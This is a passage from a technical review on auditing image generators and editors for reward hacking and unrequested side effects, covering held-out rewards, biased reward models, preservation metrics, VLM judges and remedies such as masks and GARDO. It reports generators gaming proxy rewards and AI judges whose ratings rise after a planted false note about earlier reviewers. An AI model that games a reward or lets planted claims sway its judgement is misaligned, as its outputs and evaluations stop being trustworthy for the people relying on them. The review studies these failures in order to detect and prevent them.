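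| Reward in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

For the smaller model, every reward improved both consistency with the prompt and realism. Some held-out scores fell during training, but GPT-4o still judged the result better than the starting model. For the larger model, HPS made both consistency and realism worse, which is much closer to the definition of reward hacking. The smaller model may have had more room to improve. A falling held-out score is therefore a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that training did harm overall.

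### Damage that every score misses

Held-out scores can also stay level while the pictures get worse. Optimised against each of the four rewards, Janus-Pro produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. The study tested whether reward models detect such faults, using 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible artefacts. Each model earned a point when it scored the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

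| Scoring model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| GDino | 0.58 |
| ORM | 0.56 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 |

Choosing at random in each pair would give a result between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA were therefore no better than chance, and the aesthetic score and MANIQA, another quality measure, tended to favour the faulty picture. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Someone who tracked only HPS, DeQA and the aesthetic score would be very unlikely to detect a duplicated limb.

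A detector built to find artefacts works better. The study prompted a vision-language model to look for them, refining the prompt with about 200 labelled pictures, and the model chose correctly 80% of the time. On WISE, adding the detector to HPS training raised the larger model's realism score from 0.475 to 0.661, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582. HPS had apparently raised the aesthetic score partly by making the pictures less realistic.

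Some side effects can be detected without a trained evaluator. Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, fine-tuned two generators on PickScore or HPS and measured how much brightness varied within each picture. The rewards rose, but the variance also grew by 24% to 46%, which amounts to 11% to 21% more contrast. The pictures had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting. A few lines of code can compute this variance directly from the pixels, so it cannot share a reward model's learned errors.

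### When several rewards agree

If an optimised score and a held-out score rise together, the pictures may have improved, but the two rewards may also share an error. Suppose that each reward is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the quality people want, an error common to both rewards, and an error of its own. Optimising the first reward until it rises by 3 raises each of its parts by 1. The second reward then rises by 2, although quality rises by only 1. A held-out reward without the common error would rise by 1, the same as quality.

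Scoring models can make the same errors because they were built from the same starting model. In Zhou and colleagues' test of style transfer, the optimised score compared CLIP features of the edited picture with those of a style reference. FASTER had the best optimised score of the seven methods and also the best held-out CLIP similarity to the reference. When similarity was measured with DINO, a network trained on images without text, FASTER was second worst, at 0.144 compared with 0.246 for the best method. The held-out CLIP score did not reveal this disagreement, though shared features may not explain all of it, because CLIP and DINO respond to different aspects of a picture.

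Reward models can also share biases because their training data are similar. HPS and ImageReward have different starting models, but both use prompts from DiffusionDB and paid annotators, whose instructions and tastes may overlap. In the matched pictures, both ranked White people highest. If a developer optimised HPS and monitored ImageReward, making people White would probably raise both scores.

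Datasets for newer reward models may also include older data. *HPSv3* (2025) keeps the 103,700 prompts from HPS's dataset and adds pictures from newer generators. It also uses an aesthetic predictor to select some of its real photographs, keeping the top 10% in each category. HPSv3's agreement with either HPS or that predictor is therefore partly a result of how its dataset was built.

Two rewards can disagree even when they start from the same model. PickScore and HPS both start from CLIP ViT-H/14, but PickScore did not rise consistently when HPS was the training reward. This disagreement is informative because shared errors would have pushed the two scores together. If two scores do agree, that is useful evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed.

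### Reading the curves

The following procedure works for optimised noise and for fine-tuned generators.

1. Before optimising, choose a held-out reward with a different starting model and different preference data. Add a check tied to the request, such as an object detector, which could have exposed the missing sunglasses. Then add a classifier for each attribute that should not change, and simple statistics such as contrast.
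2. Score a few hundred unoptimised pictures from the same prompts, and express every later change in standard deviations of those scores. For attributes such as perceived race, record the share of pictures in each group.
3. Run an irrelevant objective for the same number of steps, to see how much the procedure changes by itself. If the optimisation follows gradients, run the reversed objective as well.
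4. Plot each held-out measure against the gain in the optimised score instead of against training steps, so that rewards with different weights are comparable. Where possible, add unoptimised pictures that happen to have equally high scores.
5. If the optimised score levels off while held-out scores fall, go back to a checkpoint from before the fall, or limit how far training can move the generator, as GARDO does. If all the scores rise, check the attribute classifiers before accepting the gain, because common errors would look the same.
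6. Confirm the chosen checkpoint on new prompts with an evaluator that had no part in choosing it. A held-out score that decides when to stop has become part of the optimisation.
7. Ask people to compare pictures from before and after, without telling them which is which. Ask separately about quality, the match to the prompt and whether anything else about the person or scene has changed.

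## Looking for changes that nobody listed

*LatRef-Diff* shows an editor that shifted a person's gaze while adding a smile. CelebA's 40 labels do not include gaze, so an audit with one classifier per label would miss this change. Adding a gaze classifier would catch it, but not other changes that have no classifier. An auditor has to start from the pictures to find changes that nobody listed.

### Comparing pixels outside a mask

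The simplest method needs to know only where the edit may act. Somebody marks that region, called a mask, and a program compares everything outside it with the original. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match. LPIPS compares the two pictures' features inside a neural network instead, and a lower value means a closer match.

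Gourabathina and colleagues used both measures on PIE-Bench, a collection of 700 pictures with editing instructions and masks. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, judged whether each edit had succeeded. These are four of the methods they ran with Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Method | Successful edits | PSNR outside the mask | LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
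| Universal Guidance | 5.6% | 25.2 | 0.082 |
| One ordinary sample | 13.4% | 24.1 | 0.098 |
| SEGA | 27.0% | 23.6 | 0.104 |
| FreeDoM | 29.8% | 15.4 | 0.335 |

Universal Guidance preserved images best because it changed little, and it often failed to make the requested edit. The comparison between SEGA and FreeDoM is more useful because they made almost the same share of edits. FreeDoM did far more damage: its PSNR of 15.4 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 43 out of 255, while SEGA's 23.6 corresponds to about 17.

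If the mask covers the whole face, the edit can change the person's expression, age or identity without affecting either measure. A tight mask around the mouth would expose some of those changes, but it would also penalise the raised cheeks that go with a real smile.

Averaging over the picture hides small changes too. Suppose an edit removes a pair of earrings that fill 0.1% of the area outside the mask, changing those pixels by 100 each. An editor's PSNR would fall from 24.1 to 23.9, a drop too small to show that the earrings are missing.

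Some measures make the opposite error and indicate damage that people may not see. Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, removed the source picture from an editor's inputs for six of its 50 denoising steps. For the larger of two FLUX.2 editors, structural similarity outside the mask fell from 0.939 to 0.899. GPT-4.1 rated only unrequested changes, on a ten-point scale, and its score fell from 8.70 to 8.54, which was not a significant difference. Troeshestova and colleagues suggest that the method moves things by a few pixels, which structural similarity penalises heavily.

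That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 may also have missed real changes. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how well either measure agrees with human judgement here. Planting known changes of different sizes would show which ones GPT-4.1 can detect.

### Asking questions about the rest of the scene

A vision-language model can also check specific details, including details inside the mask. Gourabathina and colleagues built SEAM-Bench for this. It covers 12 types of edit with 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as a blue bicycle and a red one. Each edit comes with 7 to 13 yes-or-no questions about details that should stay the same, such as whether there is a brick wall behind the bicycle. The researchers wrote the questions from the descriptions before looking at any output.

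One model, Qwen2.5-VL, steers the edits, and another, Gemma 3, judges them. Gemma answers each question separately for the original and the edited picture. The preservation error for an edit with $m$ questions is

$$E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|q_j^{\text{after}} - q_j^{\text{before}}\right|$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that Gemma assigns to "yes". The benchmark averages $E$ over edits. If Gemma were always certain, an error of 0.2 would mean that one answer in five had flipped.

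| Method | Successful edits | Error, all edits | Error, successful edits | Subject disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 73.8% | 0.165 | 0.172 | 4.2% |
| One ordinary sample | 80.4% | 0.225 | 0.223 | 6.2% |
| TrailMix | 92.5% | 0.217 | 0.218 | 2.9% |
| FreeDoM | 37.1% | 0.371 | 0.384 | 16.2% |
| Universal Guidance | 25.8% | 0.340 | 0.330 | 25.0% |

These results are also for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Gourabathina and colleagues' method, TrailMix, runs four candidates and duplicates the promising ones. It made the most edits, but Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the original picture's layout, preserved more.

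The errors of about 0.22 are hard to interpret because Gourabathina and colleagues do not report a null edit, in which the description stays the same. The editing methods start from the noise that produced the original picture but add fresh random noise along the way, so even a null edit would probably change some answers.

The questions are still a list, though longer and more specific than a set of classifier labels. They cover what the description mentions, plus general points such as lighting and framing. If the description doesn't mention a cyclist's expression, no question will cover it. The answer to "Is there a brick wall?" also stays the same if the bricks change colour.

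The 192 stereotype edits are a separate set, with 96 towards a stereotype and 96 against one. They change attributes such as the gender of doctors, the age of judges and the colour of fire extinguishers. With one ordinary sample from Stable Diffusion XL, 89.2% of edits towards the stereotype succeeded, compared with 76.7% of edits against it. TrailMix raised these rates to 95.9% and 90.0%, narrowing the gap. The reported results cover success but not preservation, so they do not show whether changing a doctor's gender also changes the doctor's apparent age.

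### Comparing preservation only where the edit worked

An editor that returns the original picture has a preservation error of zero, even though it has ignored the instruction. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *GEditBench v2*, which ranked 16 editors on 1,200 requests from real users. GLM-Image had the highest rating for preserving the rest of the picture, at 1,109, and the lowest for following instructions, at 787. GPT Image 1.5 was almost the reverse, with 846 for preservation and 1,260 for following instructions. By the Elo formula, GLM-Image would win 82% of comparisons with GPT Image 1.5 on preservation and lose 94% on following instructions.

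The second error column for SEAM-Bench addresses this by including only successful edits. This restriction barely changes the results, because the failed edits were not faithful copies of the original. Universal Guidance lost the subject entirely in a quarter of cases there. On PIE-Bench, where it started from a lightly noised copy of the original, it mostly failed by leaving the picture unchanged. Because the same method can fail in either way, an auditor has to check which failure is occurring.

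Comparing only successful edits can favour a weak editor that succeeds only on easy requests, as probably happened with DiVE's published figure. Prompt-to-Prompt's 0.172 comes from about 177 edits and TrailMix's 0.218 from 222. A fairer comparison would use the requests on which both editors succeeded and check that both changed the target by a similar amount.

### How often these judges agree with people

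Jiang and colleagues also tested the models used as judges. Experts compared pairs of edits made from the same picture and instruction, and said which one they thought better preserved the original. The test used 3,506 pairs to check whether a model made the same choice.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% |
| PVC-Judge | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% |
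| EditReward | 67.4% |
| EditScore | 49.2% |

PVC-Judge is Qwen3-VL-8B further trained on preservation. EditReward and EditScore are reward models for editing. EditScore did no better than guessing. Agreement with the experts varied by task. For portrait retouching, where the edited region is a face, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them 81.4% of the time and PVC-Judge 75.7%.

The test probably overstates how well the judges perform. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair of edits only if the experts clearly preferred one for preservation and did not think it worse in any other respect. In practice, the edit that preserves more is often the one that does less of what the user asked, and a judge may confuse preserving more with doing less.

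PVC-Judge may also miss some changes because of its training data. For edits to people, Jiang and colleagues generated many of its training preferences automatically, using measures of facial identity, hair and body inside the edited region. None of these captures expression, and face-recognition networks learn to give one person similar embeddings whatever their expression. For added objects, Jiang and colleagues used no measure inside the edited region.

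Random mistakes by a judge make differences between editors look smaller. If experts prefer editor A in 70% of pairs and the judge is wrong 18% of the time in either direction, the judge will pick A in about 63%. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can reverse a ranking.

### What else moves a judge's rating

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, looked for systematic mistakes by adding 13 cues that should not affect the rating of the requested edit. Five judges rated each of 1,196 edits from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, quality and preservation of detail. Some cues were in the prompt, such as a false note that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly. Others were in the picture itself, such as a border or an unrelated sticker that covered at most 4% of the picture.

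They also measured how much the ratings changed without a cue. In one control, they re-saved the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and in another, they repeated the same question for 200 edits. The table gives the average change in the preservation rating.

| Judge | False note about reviewers | Sticker | Typical size of change when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.51 | −1.71 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.69 | −1.46 | 1.5 |
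| Kimi K2.5 | +0.22 | −0.74 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | +0.21 | −1.43 | 0.3 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | +0.30 | −0.45 | 0.3 |

The note raised every judge's rating even though it is clearly irrelevant. Huang and colleagues treat the sticker as a distraction because it leaves the requested edit intact, but a judge of preservation should penalize an added object that nobody asked for. They acknowledge that some of these penalties may be legitimate.

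The sticker is a useful planted side effect for an auditor. It lowered all five judges' ratings, though VIEScore's fell by less than half a point. The effect of one false sentence in the prompt was 15% to 67% as large as the sticker's, depending on the judge. A single rating from Gemini 3.5 Flash means little because, as the last column shows, its ratings typically moved by about 1.5 points when nothing had changed, as much as the average effect of the sticker.

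Comparing two edits directly introduces another bias, because the order in which they are shown affects the judge's decision. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5 Plus's decisions, while repeating the question in the same order reversed only 10.5%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only the decisions that agree, but this would discard most of this judge's decisions.

A judge can rank well on one of these tests and badly on another. Kimi K2.5's ratings moved least in response to cues, but it came third of five for stability when the order changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings moved most in response to cues, but it was the most stable when the order changed. An auditor should therefore test the judge in the format the audit will use, leaving out the request, the editor's name and any earlier scores unless the question needs them.

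### Asking what changed

A model can also compare the original with the edit and describe the differences without a list of questions. Researchers call this image difference captioning. The caption could include the shifted gaze if the model detects it and selects it as a difference to report.

It is hard to test whether a model can find unlisted changes, because a free description can be right in many ways. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) asks models to choose from possible changes that people have verified, so it doesn't need a second model to mark the answers. This tests whether a model can recognise a suggested change, but a model that does well could still fail to mention the same change unprompted.

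*MinCU* (2026) has a model describe the change and draw a box around it in each picture. The boxes are also useful in an audit, because a person can quickly check the marked area and reject an invented difference. They do not reveal differences the model missed.

### Comparing whole sets of pictures

Some side effects are too small or too variable to stand out in one pair of images. If an image editor makes most people look slightly younger, each picture may seem acceptable, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of edits. Two kinds of method look for such patterns without labels.

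*Cross-GAN Auditing* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two GANs by finding directions in their internal representations. Moving along a direction changes one feature of the generated picture, such as hair colour. The method sorts these features into those that both generators have and those that only one has, using small networks that estimate whether a picture's features are more typical of one generator or the other.

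To test the method, the researchers trained generators on celebrity photographs that excluded people with a particular attribute, then checked whether the method identified the missing attribute. The *Supplementary Material for Cross-GAN Auditing* gives a recovery score for each attribute, where 1 is the best result.

| Network that supplies the features | Hats missing | Glasses missing | Beards missing |
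|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The CLIP version found the hats and the robust version found the glasses, but none of the three did well on beards. So a method without labels is still limited by the network that turns pictures into features. Running it with several networks would find more changes. The method could in principle compare a GAN before and after fine-tuning, but it does not apply directly to diffusion models, which lack the same compact representation.

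Other methods describe the differences in words. VisDiff, which Dunlap and colleagues introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), first captions a sample of pictures from each set. A language model uses the captions to propose differences, such as "people wearing make-up". CLIP then compares each phrase with the pictures and ranks the phrases by how well they separate the sets.

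VisDiff can miss a side effect at each step. If the captions do not mention gaze, the language model cannot propose it, and if CLIP barely responds to gaze, phrases describing it will rank low. The paper warns that VisDiff is far from guaranteed to find every meaningful difference, and that errors in its component models carry over. Because CLIP does the ranking, the ranking is not an independent check on a generator optimised against CLIP or a reward model built on it.

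*RadDiff* (2026) adapts the approach to radiology. It proposes differences from 20 images per set and ranks them on the full sets. A side effect that affects 2% of edits has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in a sample of 20, so the proposal step needs repeating on different samples to find rare side effects.

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares two generators given the same prompts, as a developer needs to do after fine-tuning. It adapts VisDiff's instructions to request single concepts that CLIP can check, such as "a cluttered scene", and to rule out phrases like "more of ...". These limits make the ranking easier, but they are better suited to finding a new object than a slight change in age.

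When an auditor compares originals with edits, the requested change will usually top the list of differences. The auditor can cross it out along with its legitimate consequences. Comparing edits made at a low and a high guidance weight, or by two editors that changed the target equally, often works better because both sets then contain the requested change.

The reliability of these methods is hard to judge because few image collections come with known differences. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) found only one suitable dataset of natural variation, MetaShift, besides the test set made for VisDiff. An auditor would get a more relevant test by planting a side effect in their own images and checking whether a method finds it.

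### Confirming a proposed difference

Some proposals in a long list will fit the sampled pictures by chance, and ranking the list on the same pictures favours those that fit by chance. The auditor should therefore set aside some anchor images before the search begins and use them only to confirm proposals.

Suppose the search proposes "wearing make-up". The auditor turns it into a yes-or-no question and has a different model answer it for 300 new originals and their edits, shown one at a time and not labelled as original or edited. Make-up appears in 30 pairs, disappears in 10 and stays the same in 260. If the edit had no consistent effect, the 40 changes would split about evenly. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.002 for a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10.

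That would be convincing for a single question decided in advance, but the search may have proposed 20. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Huang and colleagues use, is less strict. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

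$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

Benjamini–Hochberg then accepts the first $k$ differences, which for independent tests keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. If the smallest of the 20 probabilities are 0.002, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05, Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first two, since 0.004 is below 0.005 but 0.009 is above 0.0075.

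Several edits of the same original are not independent evidence, so Huang and colleagues resample whole editing requests. An auditor who uses five random seeds per anchor can likewise resample whole anchors. The auditor should also ask the confirmed questions about the null edits, to rule out changes that the editor makes regardless of the request.

### Asking people without telling them the answer

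People can notice things that no model in the audit represents, but what they report depends on what they know and what they are asked. Zhou, for instance, asked the two trainees only to order X-rays by severity, not to look for other changes.

The audit should start with an open question, in which readers see the original and the edit side by side in random order, without the request, and list every difference they can find. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) had people describe 1,200 pairs of pictures in a similar way, but told them to identify at least one difference. In an audit, readers must be free to answer "none", or they will find something to report in every pair.

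Readers should see the request only after they have listed the differences they notice, and then say which of those differences it explains. Specific questions about identity, expression, age or other medical findings should come last, because asking them earlier would show readers where to look. Preservation and quality need separate questions because a side effect can make a picture more attractive. Jiang and colleagues had experts judge preservation separately from both quality and how well the picture followed the instruction, and allowed "both good" and "both bad" as answers.

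Mixing in other kinds of pair shows how far to trust the answers:

| Pair | What the answers measure |
|---|---|
| Original and real edit | Changes that the edit may have caused |
| Original and null edit | Changes that the editor makes anyway |
| Original and exact copy | How often readers report differences that do not exist |
| Original and planted change | How often readers miss a real difference |

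Huang and colleagues used a similar control when they asked people whether a cue had altered the underlying edit. They mixed 30 re-saved pictures with 150 that contained cues. One cue was a magnified copy of the edited region, placed in a corner. For this cue, 2 of 30 answers were "yes", compared with none for the re-saved pictures, and the difference was not significant. When "slightly" also counted as a yes, the totals were 11 of 30 and none, and the difference was significant. Researchers therefore need to decide how to count a middle answer before anyone sees the results.

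Their annotators knew the hypothesis, which an audit should avoid if it can. A second annotator independently labelled 60 of the pictures and agreed on 98.3% of them. High agreement is reassuring when the question is simple, but two people can overlook the same thing, especially outside their expertise. Checking chest X-rays takes radiologists, and noticing a change in someone's likeness may take a person who knows them.

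If readers find no unexpected changes in 60 randomly chosen edits, up to about 5% of all edits could still contain one, at 95% confidence. If the readers caught only 60% of the planted changes, that upper limit rises to about 8%, and it applies only to changes about as easy to see as the planted ones.

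## Limiting side effects and testing the remedy

An auditor who has confirmed a side effect can try to prevent it by restricting the edit. Each type of restriction requires different prior knowledge and fails to prevent a different kind of change.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing off-target directions | A classifier or label for each protected attribute | A longer edit for the same target change | Attributes that nobody listed |
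| Restricting the edit to a mask | The region where the change belongs | Drawing or predicting masks | Everything inside the mask |
| Staying close to the original generator | A copy of the generator, but no list of attributes | Slower or smaller gains in score | Attributes that the generator links to the target |
| Combining several rewards | Reward models with different errors | More scoring, and weights or targets to tune | Errors that the rewards share |

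Constrained guidance and factored guidance have the same requirement as direction removal, a score or label for every attribute they protect.

### Fixing one attribute can shift another

Suppose a smile classifier responds equally to the smile ($z_t$), make-up ($z_1$) and bright lighting ($z_2$), so that $s = z_t + z_1 + z_2$. An auditor has noticed the make-up but not the lighting, and holds the make-up fixed. The table gives the smallest step in each case.

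| Edit | Score | Smile | Make-up | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Make-up fixed, same score | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Make-up fixed, same smile | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

With the remedy, the lighting changes 50% more than it did without it when the edits are compared at the same classifier score. When they are compared at the same smile, the lighting changes as much as before and the make-up no longer changes. The remedy has therefore not made the editor worse for a given smile. The extra change in lighting comes from continuing to edit until the score reaches its old level.

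Holding a flawed make-up score constant can increase the unwanted change in lighting for the same change in smile. If bright light hides make-up, the make-up score might be $z_1 - 0.5z_2$. Holding that score constant turns the direction $(1, 1, 1)$ into $(1, 0.6, 1.2)$. The lighting then changes 20% more for each unit of smile, and the make-up still changes by 0.6.

### Removing a known direction

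Direction removal began with GANs, which turn a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found for each attribute a direction $n$ in which to move the code to add that attribute to a face. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they subtracted the part that the two directions share:

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

Both directions have length 1 and the codes follow a normal distribution, so in the linear model $n_1^\top n_2$ is also the correlation $r$ between the two attribute scores in generated faces. Moving one unit along the new direction changes attribute 1 by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as much as moving one unit along the original direction. At a correlation of 0.6, the edit has to go 1.25 times as far for the same effect. At 0.99, it has to go about seven times as far, which may take the code well outside the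 range on which the generator was trained.

One fixed direction per attribute works only if attributes change along straight lines. Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020), in *Hijack-GAN*, dropped that assumption. They trained a small network to predict attributes from the latent code, and at every step computed $J_k$, the direction in which attribute $k$ changes fastest at the current point. They then chose the next direction $n$ with a linear programme:

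$$\text{maximise } J_j^\top n \quad \text{subject to } An = 0$$

Here $j$ is the target, and the rows of $A$ are the directions $J_k$ of the protected attributes. The programme as written does not limit the length of $n$, so the maximum is usually infinite. If the length is limited, the solution is the same projection as in InterFaceGAN, recalculated at each step.

The recalculation helped. On StyleGAN, Hijack-GAN's constrained edits had the highest ratio of target to off-target change for almost all seven attributes. For narrow eyes, blond hair and pale skin, even its unconstrained edits had a higher ratio than InterFaceGAN's constrained ones.

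Recent editors use the same geometry in flow models. *FlowDC* (2025) handles requests for several changes by subtracting from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. This separates the requested changes from each other but doesn't separate them from unrequested ones. *h-Flow* (2026) removes the component of the edit parallel to the direction that reconstructs the source picture, and concludes that the remainder carries only new content. That conclusion is too strong because nothing guarantees that a person's age, hairstyle and background all lie along one direction. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) replaces directions with a trained editing network, arguing that the directions of different attributes often overlap.

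### Restricting the edit to a mask

A mask can protect attributes that nobody listed, provided they are outside the area being edited. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove a pneumothorax (air around the lung) from chest X-rays without removing the drain that doctors insert to treat it. An editing model guided only by a prompt could remove both.

RadEdit uses two masks, an edit mask and a keep mask. Inside the edit mask, each denoising step follows the prompt with a guidance weight of 15. Everywhere else, the model denoises without a prompt. The sampler then replaces the area inside the keep mask, here the drain, with the same area of the original image at the same noise level. Areas in neither mask can change slightly, which avoids visible seams.

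This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set. A classifier trained on data in which drains and pneumothorax nearly always occurred together was 93.3% accurate on real X-rays and 17.9% accurate on the edited ones. A second classifier, trained on other data, was 93.7% accurate on the real X-rays and 81.7% accurate on the edited ones, so most of the edits had probably removed the air, and failed edits probably don't explain most of the first classifier's errors.

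Pérez-García and colleagues tried predicting the masks with DiffEdit, an existing method that compares the diffusion model's predictions under two prompts. The predicted masks overlapped poorly with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax (a Dice score of 18 out of 100) and often included the drain, so the entanglement seen in the edits also appeared in the masks.

Masks cannot separate attributes that occupy the same pixels. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows that earlier editing models changed a patient's predicted race or age while adding edema. Its own model restricts the edit to a region, which prevents such changes outside that region but not inside it. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (2026) instead uses masks to control the generator's attention, the mechanism through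 which parts of the image influence one another.

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, train the editor to find the region to edit on its own. The editor runs two denoising paths, one that reconstructs the source and one that follows the request. At each step, a learned gate sets how much of each path to use at each location. Finally, the editor pastes the original pixels back outside a mask derived from the gate.

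An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, changed nothing else and had acceptable quality. Two readers who did not know which method made each picture also judged 240 edits per method.

| Method | Valid, 2,400 requests | Unrequested change, 2,400 requests | Valid, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and pasting | 93.5% | 0.8% | 93.3% |
| Pasting only | 91.8% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| RadEdit | 82.7% | 7.0% | 82.1% |

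The gate adds little to pasting, with a difference of four edits in the readers' assessments. Both new editors trained on pairs of X-rays from the same patient that differed in the requested finding. This training may explain more of their lead over RadEdit than the gate does.

Afaq and Raza also measure preservation in regions chosen independently of the mask. The output outside the mask is copied from the original by construction, so zero error there would not be evidence of preservation. Even with this measure, low error did not reliably indicate valid edits. When they removed the part of training that rewards the requested change, the error fell slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.0071, but the share of valid edits fell to 77.8%.

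### Staying close to the original generator

A picture can stay close to its anchor image and still be one that the generator would never make. Chang and colleagues therefore restrict the path by which the generator produces it. They first find a denoising path that ends at the source picture, then add a small push $u_t$ at each step to minimise

$$\int \tfrac{1}{2}\|u_t\|^2\,dt - r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward of the finished picture. Each round carries the reward's gradient backwards along the path, updates the pushes and runs the path again.

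In their text-guided face edits, this method raised CLIPScore to 0.344, almost as high as gradient ascent, which had doubled CLIPScore without improving ImageReward. This method also raised ImageReward, from −0.240 to 0.098. It changed the pictures more than gradient ascent did, with an LPIPS of 0.225 compared with 0.125, so choosing the method that changed them less would have meant choosing the worse edits.

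Fine-tuning methods usually penalize the KL divergence from the original generator. The best generator under this penalty is the reweighted distribution from the earlier model, so attributes that correlate with the score still change with it. A stronger penalty only makes both those attributes and the target change less.

The penalty also slows improvement, including where the reward is right. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. Each training step works as follows:

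1. The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt, and the proxy reward scores them. A picture's advantage is how far its score exceeds the group's average.
2. If the advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the image network DINOv3. Good pictures that differ from the rest therefore count for more.
3. GARDO compares the proxy with two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. For each score, $w$ is the share of other pictures that a picture beats. The uncertainty is

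$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_{\text{ImageReward}} + w_{\text{aesthetic}}\right)$$

4. The KL penalty applies only to the pictures with the highest $U$, at first the top 10%. This share grows when average uncertainty exceeds its recent maximum and shrinks when it falls below its recent minimum.
5. The current generator replaces the reference generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 steps at most.

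A picture that ranks above 90% of the others on the proxy, but above only 30% and 40% on the other two scores, has an uncertainty of 0.55 and would probably receive the penalty. A picture that ranks above 90% on all three has an uncertainty of zero.

The main test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Training | GenEval (optimised) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
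|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoided about 85% of the fall in HPSv3 seen in that training. The ordinary penalty gave better PickScore and HPSv3 results but a much lower GenEval score. The two methods' GenEval gains were closer to equal in a test with a different training algorithm. The ordinary penalty reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 of 10.04, while GARDO reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17.

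He and colleagues also count ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen, although GARDO uses both to decide where the penalty applies. Similarly, DINOv3 supplies the features for both rewarding and measuring diversity. PickScore and HPSv3 are more convincing evidence because GARDO does not use them.

Because the reference is reset, the penalty limits how fast the generator moves but not how far it moves in total. When the generator was rewarded for legible text, the held-out HPSv3 score was still falling slowly, from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400.

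GARDO also cannot detect an error that its scores share. In one experiment, HPS was the proxy and ImageReward was one of the two checks. Magid and colleagues found that both are biased towards White people, so GARDO might not penalize a shift in that direction.

### Combining several rewards

Optimising several rewards at once makes it harder to raise one by lowering another. However, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that adding the rewards together still leads to reward hacking.

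Many methods minimise $C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$, where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ are their weights and $C$ is a constant target, the same for every prompt. But the best score that an acceptable picture can reach varies between prompts. When that best score is below $C$, training keeps trying to raise the score after the picture is as good as it can be.

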